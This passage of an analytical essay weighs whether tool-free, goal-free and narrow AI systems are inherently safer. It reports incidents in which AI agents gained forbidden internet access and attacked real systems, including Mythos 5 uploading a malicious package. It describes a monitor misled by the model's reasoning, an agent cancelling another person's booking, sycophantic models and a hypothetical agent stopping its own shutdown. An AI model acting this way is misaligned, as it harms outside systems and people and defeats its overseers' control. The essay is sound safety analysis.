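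That estimate is plausible, given how explicit the reasoning was, but it may be too optimistic. During its review, OpenAI used what it had learned from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. The main model involved was also comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and the same monitor might have less reasoning to read if the agents ran on a model like Astra.

Readable reasoning did not limit the damage by itself, and the safeguard that could have used it was off. Even a working monitor needs someone to act on its warnings. A team at OpenAI had seen an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was.

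OpenAI now requires monitoring of the chain of thought whenever it trains or evaluates a model at least as capable as Sol with tools. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These precautions are sensible, but they are active, procedural safeguards that have to work every time. Davies and Bearman note that outside testers have since found weaknesses in the monitors' coverage of the company's agent activity.

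## Models without tools

The agents that attacked Hugging Face could run commands. A model without tools can write a command that deletes a database, but the command has no effect until a person or program runs it. Supporters of tool-free models consider this a safety property of the design because whoever reads an answer can ignore it.

### Oracle AI and tool AI

The claim is older than today's language models. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) studied an Oracle AI, a system that can act only by answering questions. They assumed it would be far more intelligent than people and that its goals might be flawed. After reviewing ways to control one, they concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. An oracle with a goal of its own could choose answers that advance that goal, such as answers that manipulate its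 users into asking easier questions.

Holden Karnofsky, then a co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought such discussions assumed too much. They pictured an agent trapped in a box, whereas most software was not an agent at all. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, used Google Maps as the example. It scores many possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver can take it, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky called this a tool and set out how it differs from an agent:

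| | Agent | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Calculate which action would maximise some quantity, using the existing data | The same calculation |
| Step 2 | Carry out that action | Show a person the action, its likely effects and other high-scoring options |

If programmers can separate the two steps, they can leave out the instruction to act. Karnofsky expected advanced AI to work this way by default, because nearly all existing software did. He also argued that a tool wants nothing and so has no reason to deceive anyone. But a lack of tools does not guarantee that a model has no goals, because training could give it a goal even if it cannot act on that goal directly.

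One objection was that a system may need to act to gather data. Karnofsky replied that a tool could treat its data as fixed and recommend collecting more. Over time, people could let it skip particular reviews that had proved unnecessary. This is sensible engineering, but each skipped review makes the system a little more like an agent.

Another problem is that the person sees only a summary of the calculation. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the independent writer Gwern, cites Stuart Armstrong's point that the summary may omit a drawback people would care about, or describe the plan in the most attractive way. Although a driver can judge a route from a map, few people could judge a long plan for reorganising a company from a page of highlights.

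### Gwern's argument that tools become agents

Gwern's main objection is that tool AI would not last, because agents are worth more to the people who use them. For instance, customers would rather be taken to their destination than given excellent directions.

Part of the argument is about speed. If a person's check takes a share *h* of a task's time, making everything else instantaneous can speed the task up by a factor of at most 1 ÷ *h*. Suppose a model takes nine minutes to draft a contract and a lawyer takes one minute to check it. The check is 10% of the total time, so removing it would save little. If a later model drafts the contract in six seconds, the check is about 91% of the total, and removing it would make the process eleven times faster. The incentive to remove the person therefore grows as the model gets faster, even if the check is as useful as before.

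The check may also become less useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Gwern writes that by around 2007 human mistakes, including misplaced mouse clicks, were increasingly deciding games.

The other part of the argument is that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to learn from, run an experiment, or spend longer on a hard problem. It can also refrain from acting, so in principle it can do anything a tool can. Language models gained much of their ability by predicting a fixed body of text, which involves no action in the world. This is a reasonable objection, but it shows only that a tool can become very capable. A developer can still make the tool more useful by letting it act.

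*Tools want to become agents*, a short online post, adds that a tool might itself recommend being turned into an agent. If someone asks it for the best plan using the available resources, the best plan may be to let the AI carry out the work, since the AI is one of those resources.

### What happened to chat models

ChatGPT could only write text when it launched in November 2022. Less than four months later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) announced connections to a web browser, a program that runs code, and outside services such as travel booking. Users had been asking for such connections since the launch. As a precaution, the browser could at first fetch pages but not submit forms, and the code ran without internet access, a restriction OpenAI called "the right initial tradeoff".

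At that stage, tools were mostly added at deployment. The user switched on a plugin, and the scaffold put a description of it into the prompt. By April 2025, tools had become part of training too. OpenAI (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach its o3 and o4-mini models how and when to use tools.

Adoption then grew quickly. In March, *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million* (Kahn, 2026) described OpenAI's coding agent as a gateway to AI agents for business. *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (Axios, 2026) reported more than 5 million weekly users by June. About a fifth were knowledge workers, whose numbers were growing more than three times as fast as software developers'. *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) reported that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

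Gwern was right about the direction of development and the commercial reason for it. Karnofsky had considered that people might build agents to gain power over rivals, and said they would be ignoring conventional wisdom out of "shortsighted greed". The actual change was more gradual. Customers wanted tools, so a company added restricted ones one at a time, each with precautions. Chat without tools still exists and is enough for many questions. But the prediction that developers would build tool AI held for only a few months after ChatGPT's release.

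### Three meanings of "no tools"

People who call a model tool-free may mean that the developer never trained it to use tools, that the present deployment gives it none, or that its machine has no network connection. These protections are easy to confuse, and different people can reverse them:

| What is missing | Who can supply it | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Training in the use of tools | The developer, or anyone with a copy of the model | Further training, or sometimes just written instructions |
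| Tools in this deployment | The developer, a customer or a user | A few lines of code, or a click in a menu |
| A network connection | Whoever runs the machine | A changed setting, or new hardware if the machine has none |

A model that follows written instructions well can use tools it has never seen, though perhaps clumsily. The 2023 plugins worked because the model could read a description of a tool and write a suitable request. Leaving tool use out of training may therefore not prevent it, although this seems the most permanent of these limits because it is in the model itself. A model that has learned tool use through reinforcement learning keeps the skill when someone switches the tools off.

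Deploying a model without tools is a stronger protection while it lasts. If the scaffold contains no code that runs the model's output, the model cannot run a command, however persuasive or hostile its text is. This protection against direct action is inherent because it does not depend on detecting danger. However, it may not last. A business that buys access to a model can write its own scaffold in an afternoon. A user can also get around the restriction without any code, by pasting the model's commands into a terminal and pasting back the results.

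A missing network connection limits where an agent can act, but the agent can still delete files on its own computer. A model can also run in one data centre while its commands run on a machine somewhere else, so an inspector who checks only the data centre will miss that machine's network connection. Unless the machine has no network hardware, its isolation depends on software settings that somebody has to configure correctly and maintain.

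### Four test incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic discovered in July 2026 that such a setting had been wrong. It regularly tests its Claude models on "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a target machine and retrieve hidden information. The models need tools to do this, so other people's safety depended on isolating the test from the internet.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which models broke into real systems. The prompts said the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The seven runs each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work with no human turns. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

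The same outside company had built all the exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the first public account, attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company knew at the time that the connection was open. The earliest incident took place in January, but Anthropic began looking for incidents only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs and missed one of the four incidents.

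Isolation therefore depended on the test environment, which the people responsible for it wrongly believed was isolated. The sentence in the prompt did not isolate the models, and it may have made matters worse by giving them a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic thinks telling the models about the connection might have changed their behaviour.

Anthropic at first considered the incidents more an operational failure than a model failure. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had discounted evidence that the targets were real and pursued their task recklessly. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the target was real, the model still took harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model stopped by itself after identifying its target as real,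 but in most reruns it continued.

These findings make the isolation more important. An open connection would matter less if a model could be trusted to stop at the first sign of a real target. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked, but it also wants models to behave well when other safeguards fail.

A monitor might not have helped in the worst case. When Anthropic later ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. In other Anthropic tests, monitors designed to detect models leaving their test environments caught the behaviour reliably.

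According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it access. In the other test, the testers did not know they had connected the model. In both cases, the test settings rather than anything in the model determined whether it was isolated.

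Removing the command line would have prevented the incidents, however the network was set up. But the tests were meant to measure how well a model can break into computers, and they couldn't measure that with a model that can only describe an attack. A fairer alternative would be a test network with no physical route to the internet, or at least a check before each test that no machine can reach the internet. Anthropic lists such checks among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

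### The person who reads the answer

A model without tools can still do harm by changing what people believe or do. Gwern points out that even Google Maps has this effect, because so many drivers follow its directions that traffic changes and sometimes gets worse.

*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people took part in short online debates against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, it was more persuasive in 64.4% of the cases where human and AI opponents differed in persuasiveness. Without them, its advantage over people was not statistically significant.

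Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran much larger experiments, with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. Personal information made little difference here. Further training for persuasion increased a model's effect on opinions by as much as 51%, and changes to the prompt by as much as 27%. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their statements less accurate. Both studies measured what people reported shortly after a conversation, not how they voted, but the models achieved these effects with text alone.

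A model can mislead people without aiming to persuade them. Training on users' approval can make it sycophantic, meaning it tells them what they want to hear. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the sycophantic answers as better, which made the problem harder for them to notice.

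The danger is greater for someone who is losing touch with reality. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 16 scripted conversations in which a simulated user became increasingly delusional. The models often went along with the delusion and offered a safety intervention in only about a third of the turns that called for one. Because the conversations were scripted, the study does not measure how many people come to harm.

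Serious cases appear to be a small share of real conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the model might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases made up fewer than one in 1,000. But on a service with 100 million conversations a day, a rate of one in 2,000 would mean 50,000 severe cases a day. The study also could not establish what users did afterwards.

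Expert readers are better at spotting a bad answer, but they miss some too. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, six written cases to diagnose with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the advice on three cases contained planted errors. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. The trial was small and the doctors were not treating real patients, but they had the knowledge and training that human checking is supposed to rely on.

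However, people do not always follow a model's recommendations. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems. The models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than those who used whatever sources they liked. Some participants left out important symptoms, and others did not take up a correct suggestion. People are therefore an unpredictable safeguard, because they can miss good advice as well as reject bad advice. A developer cannot assume that they will catch most errors just because they are free to reject what the model recommends.

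### What the absence of tools removes

A model without tools cannot take harmful actions itself; a person has to act on its output. Smith (2025) reported in November that Anthropic had disrupted what the company called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run predominantly by AI. A model without tools could have advised the attackers, but they would have had to carry out the attack themselves.

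Suppose an attack takes 1,000 commands. An agent that issues one every ten seconds finishes in less than three hours, perhaps overnight while nobody is watching. A person who spends a minute copying each command and returning the result needs almost 17 hours. Attacking a hundred targets at once would take a hundred such people, or one operator running a hundred copies of the agent. Copying each command by hand also gives an honest user a chance to notice that something has gone wrong, but it only delays a criminal, who wants the attack to succeed.

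Removing tools does less to prevent harm that passes through a person anyway. A model that can explain how to make a poison can still do so without tools, and a single popular model can give the same bad advice to millions of people on the same day. The total harm may build up slowly, with no incident that triggers an alarm. Responsibility can also shift to the user, as it did to the nurse blamed for a chatbot's errors, because the record shows only that an employee pasted in the command.

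It is defensible to claim that a model without tools is inherently safer than the same model with a command line, but only with respect to actions that no person carries out, and only as long as nobody connects it to one. The comparison is fair for a job that consists of answering questions, such as explaining a tax form, where lacking tools has little effect on the work. The restriction makes repairing software much slower, because a person has to run every test and paste back every error. After dozens of errors, that person may also stop reading the commands before running them.

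## Predictors trained to have no goals

A model without tools has no direct means of acting, but its training may still have given it goals. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed building an AI without goals. His design, Scientist AI, would estimate how likely statements are to be true without preferring any outcome. He founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, in 2025 to build it. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* compares this neutrality to the laws of physics, under which an apple falls the same way whoever is sleeping beneath it.

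The hazard is that a model acquires goals nobody chose. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) traces this to two stages of ordinary training. A model first learns to imitate human text, and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Developers then reward answers that people approve of, which favours answers that influence people. A fair test would compare a predictor trained to have no goals with a language model that was trained in this ordinary way and forecasts equally well.

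### How Scientist AI is meant to work

Bengio and colleagues published the design in 2025 and set it out more formally in 2026. It begins with the training data, where software labels most text as a record of what somebody said. In an example from Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, a company states that its product is safe. The data then include the fact that the company said this, but leave open whether the product is safe. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of running programs count as observed facts about the world.

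A component called the Explainer proposes statements that might account for the evidence, and the Predictor estimates their probabilities. Suppose someone asks whether the company will recall its product this year, and the Explainer proposes that the product has a manufacturing defect. The Predictor gives the defect a probability of 0.3. It puts the chance of a recall at 0.8 if there is a defect and 0.05 if there is none. The overall probability is then

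0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.275.

In practice the system would average over a sample of such explanations. The Predictor can also answer directly, without the Explainer. If its direct answer were 0.6, the two answers would conflict, and training penalises such inconsistencies.

Training targets the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach by starting from broad assumptions and updating them on all the data. The training score depends only on a fixed set of past data, so the Predictor cannot improve its score by manipulating its readers or through any other effect of its predictions. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the same is true of the Explainer, because training rewards hypotheses only for their explanatory power. Bengio and colleagues call this property consequence invariance. It also requires that developers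 not choose between versions of the Predictor based on what happened after their release.

### Why a dangerous Predictor should be rare

Without an incentive to influence the world, a network could still acquire a goal by accident. Training searches a vast range of possible networks, and it might find one that predicts well most of the time while pursuing an aim of its own. Bengio and colleagues reply with a mathematical bound:

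chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

If all possible networks are grouped by how well they score, *R* is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group before training, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous network would be at most one in a million.

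Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, and the Predictor, which is supposed to check the chatbot, wrongly approves 100 critical messages to each user. If one network in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of networks making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They say this figure is only an illustration and their theorem does not assume independence.

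The errors could easily have a shared cause, as with the three safeguards that all missed the same requests. A Predictor that underestimated the harm of slow emotional manipulation might approve most of the 10,000 messages, and such a flaw need not be rare. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate can fail if the dangerous errors barely affect the training score.

Their case for a small *C* is stronger, because training contains no signal that points towards dangerous networks. But nobody can calculate either number directly. The bound also leaves out honest mistakes, deliberate misuse and training data chosen to mislead the Predictor.

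### What LawZero has built and measured

Scientist AI was still mostly a theory in late 2026. The 2026 paper reports no experiments, and it gives requirements for labelling the training data but no finished method for doing so. In July, Patriquin (2026) reported in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that LawZero had about 40 staff and had not decided what its eventual product would be. Its immediate aim was to build a guardrail for other companies' models. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November, LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

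Researchers at LawZero found that existing language models can detect dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. A model might therefore be able to tell training from ordinary use, which would make tests of its behaviour less reliable. *Latent Coherence* (2026) examines whether leading models give consistent probabilities when inferring a hidden cause. It cites earlier evidence that models break simpler rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to one. This is only weak evidence against Scientist AI, because its training would penalise such mistakes, but general ability evidently does not guarantee consistency.

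Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for a podcast, reports two criticisms of the approach. It may be less sound in practice than on paper, and it may arrive too late because leading models advance quickly and cost a lot to match. A guardrail for existing models partly avoids the second problem, since LawZero would not have to replace those models, but the guardrail would still need a Predictor good enough to foresee what they might do.

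### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Ordinary language models also begin as predictors of text. The online post *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, written about three months after OpenAI described its o1 reasoning model, argues that developers should stay close to this kind of training. A model that imitates people has little pressure to exceed human ability and only tries to produce a plausible next word.

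The post accepts some reinforcement learning to make models helpful, but objects to "open-ended" reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving hard problems by any method that works. The reward then depends on a whole sequence of words, so training favours planning ahead. It also favours any chain of thought that leads to the right result, whether or not it reflects the model's actual reasoning.

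One commenter replied that the comparison should be between models of equal ability. Suppose a large model learns to do a type of arithmetic in a single pass, so nobody can see how it works. A smaller model can't do this, but reinforcement learning teaches it to write out the steps. People can read those steps, and can change one to check whether the answer changes too. The post's author answered that avoiding dangerous abilities should come first, and that an imitative model can also write out its steps. The commenter had hoped that reinforcement learning would give companies less reason to build models that reason without writing out their steps. GPT-6 Astra's large gains in this kind of reasoning suggest that this has not happened.

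The commenter also asked why the same criticism should not apply to training on human approval. The author replied that this training adds little ability. That is a weak answer to the concern about unwanted goals, because such training can teach a model to flatter its users without making it more capable.

Another commenter pointed out that rewarding correct answers to set questions is different from rewarding changes in the world. The author agreed that the second kind of reward is more dangerous and expected it to become common. Developers have since moved toward it by training agents on long tasks with tools.

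Bengio and colleagues disagree with the post about imitation, which they consider one source of the problem. Lu and Bengio suggest that imitated human drives could explain why some models break safety rules to protect other AI systems, even when doing so doesn't help with the user's task. If this hypothesis is correct, avoiding reinforcement learning is not enough.

A text predictor can reproduce the aims of a harmful author, a problem that Hubinger and colleagues examined in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). Given the first half of a fraudster's email, an accurate predictor writes the second half. The author may be harder to identify in other cases, such as when someone asks for a security report dated 2035. If AI systems will write most such reports by then, the most probable text is what one of those systems would write, including any attempt to mislead the reader.

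Scientist AI would treat the email as something a fraudster wrote and estimate separately whether the offer was genuine. This works only if the Predictor distinguishes whether a claim is true from what people tend to say about it. Outside science, most training data record what people said, so "the offer is genuine" could come to mean "people would call the offer genuine". To prevent this, the Explainer must always include the truth of a claim among the possible reasons someone made it. Bengio and colleagues assume that this method works, but say the assumption needs testing.

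### A predictor inside a loop

Suppose LawZero succeeds completely and produces a perfect Predictor with no goals. A programmer then writes "move the user up the waiting list for the gym class" in a file, along with a short program that repeats three steps:

1. List the requests it could send to the gym's booking system, and ask the Predictor how likely each is to achieve the goal.
2. Send the request with the highest probability.
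3. Give the Predictor the result and start again.

The Predictor might estimate a 20% chance of success for waiting for a cancellation, 25% for writing to the gym, and 99% for cancelling the booking of the person at the front of the queue. All three answers are honest, but the program still cancels the other person's booking. Lu and Bengio describe a real case with the same result. An Australian asked an agent based on Claude whether it could move him up from fourth place on a waiting list. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, removed the person at the front and could not undo it.

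A goal that takes longer could lead to worse behaviour. If the task lasts a month, the most effective first action might be to stop anyone from switching the program off. The program would then choose that action because it had the highest number, even though the Predictor had no wish to survive.

The goal has therefore moved from the network to the scaffold, where an engineer can read it, as in a language agent. The Predictor could also expose the problem if the program had it estimate how likely each request was to take away someone else's place. But anyone who controls the scaffold can change the goal or leave out that estimate. A commenter on the reinforcement learning post made a similar point about language models, which need little more than tools and a prompt telling them to keep pursuing a goal.

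Bengio and colleagues do not dispute this. They want any goals to be written in code that people can audit, and their safety argument does not cover agents built around the Predictor. According to Wiblin, Bengio has since extended the design and believes it can produce a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Those guarantees would have to cover the scaffold as well as the Predictor.

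### Predictions that change what they predict

Even without a loop, a published prediction can affect the world. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the Predictor's published forecast is 5%, but a 99% chance if the forecast is 99%, because depositors would panic. Either forecast would be accurate.

A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between its probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. An accurate forecast of probability *p* has an expected score of *p* × (1 − *p*), which is 0.0475 for the 5% forecast and 0.0099 for the 99% forecast. A system trained on the scores of its published forecasts could therefore learn to announce 99% and ruin the bank.

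Scientist AI is not supposed to learn from those scores. Its scaffold would query the Predictor about the effect of announcing each figure, then choose between the consistent figures by a written rule, such as preferring the one with less predicted harm. It could also withhold the forecast. This design removes the Predictor's incentive to cause a panic, but safety then depends partly on the rule.

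Bengio and colleagues give a more precise example. A number starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each turn. If the published forecast gives a chance of moving up between 25% and 75%, that becomes the actual chance. A predictor with the goal of reaching 10 could forecast a 75% chance of moving up whenever the number was below 10, and 25% whenever it was above. Consequence invariance rules this out. Up and down are mirror images in this game, so a Predictor that favours moving up at −3 must favour moving down by the same amount at 3, and it cannot favour 10 over −10. It could still steer the number towards zero, because that treats both sides alike. The protection works only if the harmful outcome has an equally likely counterpart, and it is hard to say what that would be for a bank failure.

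Ordinary engineering could also bring the hazard back. A company might train five versions of the Predictor, publish forecasts from each for a month and keep the most accurate version. This would select for forecasts that made themselves come true. The design forbids this, but companies often compare products by their live results, and customers would have no reason to object. Consequence invariance is therefore partly a procedural safeguard, since it lasts only as long as developers follow the training rules.

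### Using the Predictor to check other systems

LawZero's main answer to the demand for agents is to let the Predictor check what other systems do. In Lu and Bengio's example, an agent proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor estimates the chance that the patch will interrupt an essential service, and the surrounding software blocks the patch if that chance is too high.

The rule compares the log-odds of harm with and without the action. For a probability *p*, the log-odds are ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). Suppose the patch would raise the chance of an interruption from 0.1% to 1%. The log-odds would rise by 2.3, from −6.9 to −4.6, so a guardrail with a limit of 1 would block the patch.

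Ten actions that each add 0.5 to the log-odds of harm would all pass. If their effects accumulated, they would raise the chance of harm from 0.1% to about 13%. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest a budget for total risk. Their method also assumes that doing nothing is the cautious choice, which may be wrong when the proposed action is to patch a serious security flaw.

This guardrail is an active safeguard, so it is useless if someone leaves it off, as OpenAI did with its monitors during the Hugging Face attack. A Predictor without goals would be inherently safer than one with goals, but the agent it checks would still have its own goals and abilities.

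The guardrail could still be better than a monitor based on the same model as the agent, because it would be less likely to share the agent's weaknesses. It would probably share some, though, because the Predictor would learn from much of the same human text as other models. Labelling claims could also help. In the Mythos 5 incident, the model's reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitors into treating real targets as simulated. Scientist AI would record the model's description of the targets as a claim and estimate separately whether they were real, but LawZero has yet to demonstrate that this prevents such failures.

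### Evidence that a predictor has no goals

With complete training records, an inspector could check that neither the rewards nor the choice between versions depended on what happened after release. Passing this check would establish that the Predictor had no incentive to influence the world, though it might still have acquired a goal by accident.

Behavioural tests could look for such a goal. Testers could ask the Predictor whether a fault justifies shutting it down, then ask the same about an unrelated program with an equally serious fault. Errors made without such a goal should not consistently favour the Predictor. Games like the one with the moving number would also be useful, because testers know exactly which symmetry to check. Bengio and colleagues also suggest testing whether answers stay consistent under rephrasing and translation, and whether the Predictor treats a claim differently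 from the fact that someone made it.

They also propose searching for dangerous Predictors among many that score about equally well. Finding many dangerous ones would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would not prove it. *R* is especially hard to estimate because it describes untrained networks, and almost no untrained network predicts well enough to compare with a finished Predictor.

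A network may also have knowledge that never appears in its answers. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) argued that Scientist AI might withhold knowledge but would not lie. A guardrail that withholds knowledge could still be dangerous unless it also blocks actions when the Predictor is uncertain.

Before trusting a test that finds no goals, testers should check that it can find a goal when there is one. They could train some Predictors with rewards for real-world outcomes, mix them with ordinary ones and see whether a separate team can tell them apart. The team would need to test the Predictors under the conditions of normal use, in case they can recognise training.

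## Narrow systems

A narrow system is supposed to be safe because it lacks the ability to act against people, whereas a predictor without goals is supposed to lack a reason to. Supporters of narrow systems claim that a system competent in only one field, such as weather forecasting, cannot plan against its operators, because it would need to understand people, computers, money and its own situation. They argue that if a system understands none of these, its goals hardly matter.

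The hazard is a system's ability to plan and act outside its assigned job. A fair test compares a narrow system with a general model that does the same job equally well.

### Three versions of the claim

Eric Drexler, who later proposed open agencies, gave the most detailed argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that unused skills take up memory and computing time, so a training process that penalises resource use will remove them. An efficient translation system will never plan a route for a vehicle, he wrote, just as a race car cannot carry a busload of passengers. Skills far from a system's task would be "reliably absent". The argument requires that the task be limited in space, time and scope, and that training penalise both resource use and any effects outside the task.

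Drexler also argued that a system's information limits what it can do. It cannot use facts it never received, and it can infer only so much from the facts it has. For example, nobody could work out the contents of a Wikipedia article from knowledge of physics alone.

But Drexler did not want to limit every system's knowledge. A good translator has to know about sport, chemistry and human motives, and he thought a translation system could know more than any person and still do nothing except translate. His claim is mainly about the task a system is trained for, so it covers systems that most people would not call narrow.

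The translation example is out of date, because general language models now translate well and also write programs and plan journeys. A company with many customers can sell each skill to somebody, whereas Drexler treated unused skills as waste. Suppose 100 tasks need 100 narrow models at $2 million each, while one general model costs $100 million. The general model is then half the price, even though each customer uses only a small part of it. Drexler observed that developers can spread the cost of training over many copies of a system. They can also spread it over many tasks, which can favour a single general model.

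The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, sees the danger in combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. His essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, last revised in March 2025) proposes that developers build systems with only one or two of these properties. A driverless car is autonomous and capable but not general. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly capable but neither autonomous nor general. A system does not have to be narrow, however, because a capable and general chat model would also fit his proposal if it could not act by itself. On the essay's website, Aguirre accepts that the systems he favours "would still pose many risks".

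A lack of generality is probably the hardest of Aguirre's three limits for an outsider to undo. A customer can make a chat model autonomous with a short scaffold, but nobody can quickly make AlphaFold general.

Microsoft's version is the loosest. In November 2025 the head of its AI division, Mustafa Suleyman, announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence". Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* describes systems that "tend towards the domain specific" and do not have high degrees of autonomy. A version of the essay in Business & Finance calls this "a safer path forward". The essay's examples include distinct fields, such as medical diagnosis and clean energy, but also AI companions that would ease the mental load of daily life, raise productivity and teach. A companion that did all this would need to know about most of its user's life, so the safety case must rest on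 control rather than narrowness. Suleyman (2025), in *MAI’s Superintelligence Team is built to pursue a bold new vision*, describes the aim as advanced AI "designed to remain controllable".

### A weather model that cannot plot

The claim fits the model that Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in August 2026 well. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the model's three-day forecasts of tropical cyclones are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The company trained it on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and the records of nearly 5,000 storms. It predicts the next state of the atmosphere from the present one, and repeats this step to forecast up to 15 days ahead. It also forecasts everyday weather, so its scope is somewhat wider than tropical cyclones.

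The model receives quantities such as temperature, pressure and wind, and it produces more of the same. It has no knowledge of the people who run it and no output through which to deceive them. With every other safeguard switched off, it would still only produce a forecast. It is inherently safer than an equally accurate general agent with respect to planning against its operators. (It is no safer in this respect than the physics-based models it competes with, which could not plot either.)

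The protection should also last, even though Google DeepMind has released the model's weights and anyone can train it further. Teaching it language and planning would amount to building a different model, and a person who wanted a scheming agent would find it much easier to start with something else.

A weather model's remaining hazards are those of any forecast. If the forecast is wrong, people may stay in a storm's path or leave their homes for nothing. In October 2026, conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head for southeastern Louisiana, while Google DeepMind's model correctly predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start. But DeepMind's model predicted the storm's strength less well than the blend of models used by the US National Hurricane Center, as Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*.

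AI weather models commonly underestimate the strength of tropical cyclones, and *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes this tendency as persistent. The risk is greatest for storms unlike any in the training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this on an older model, FourCastNet, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained some copies on weather from 1979 to 2015 and others on the same records without storms of Category 3 to 5, the strongest on the usual scale. They then ran both on 20 Category 5 storms from later years.

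The copies trained without any strong storms forecast ordinary weather and storm paths as well as the others did, but they failed badly at forecasting storm strength. Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 miles per hour in 24 hours in 2023, but these copies predicted that it would weaken at first and then recover slowly to a moderate Category 3. Nothing in the output indicated that the forecast was wrong. Removing the same amount of data at random did not cause this failure, so it came from the missing storms. Copies that lacked strong storms from only one ocean region did better because they had learned from storms elsewhere.

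Google DeepMind's model was trained on data that included strong storms, so the equivalent danger for it would be a storm stronger than any on record. Sun and colleagues tested only one model, but they expect their finding to apply to other current models.

Generating more scenarios helps with some rare events. The model produced 50 at a time in 2025 and now produces 1,000. If a disastrous storm has a probability of 1 in 200, the chance that at least one of 50 independent scenarios shows it is 1 − 0.995^50, or about 22%. With 1,000 scenarios, the chance is over 99%. But these figures hold only if the model gives the storm the right probability. If the model cannot represent such a storm at all, all 1,000 scenarios will miss it.

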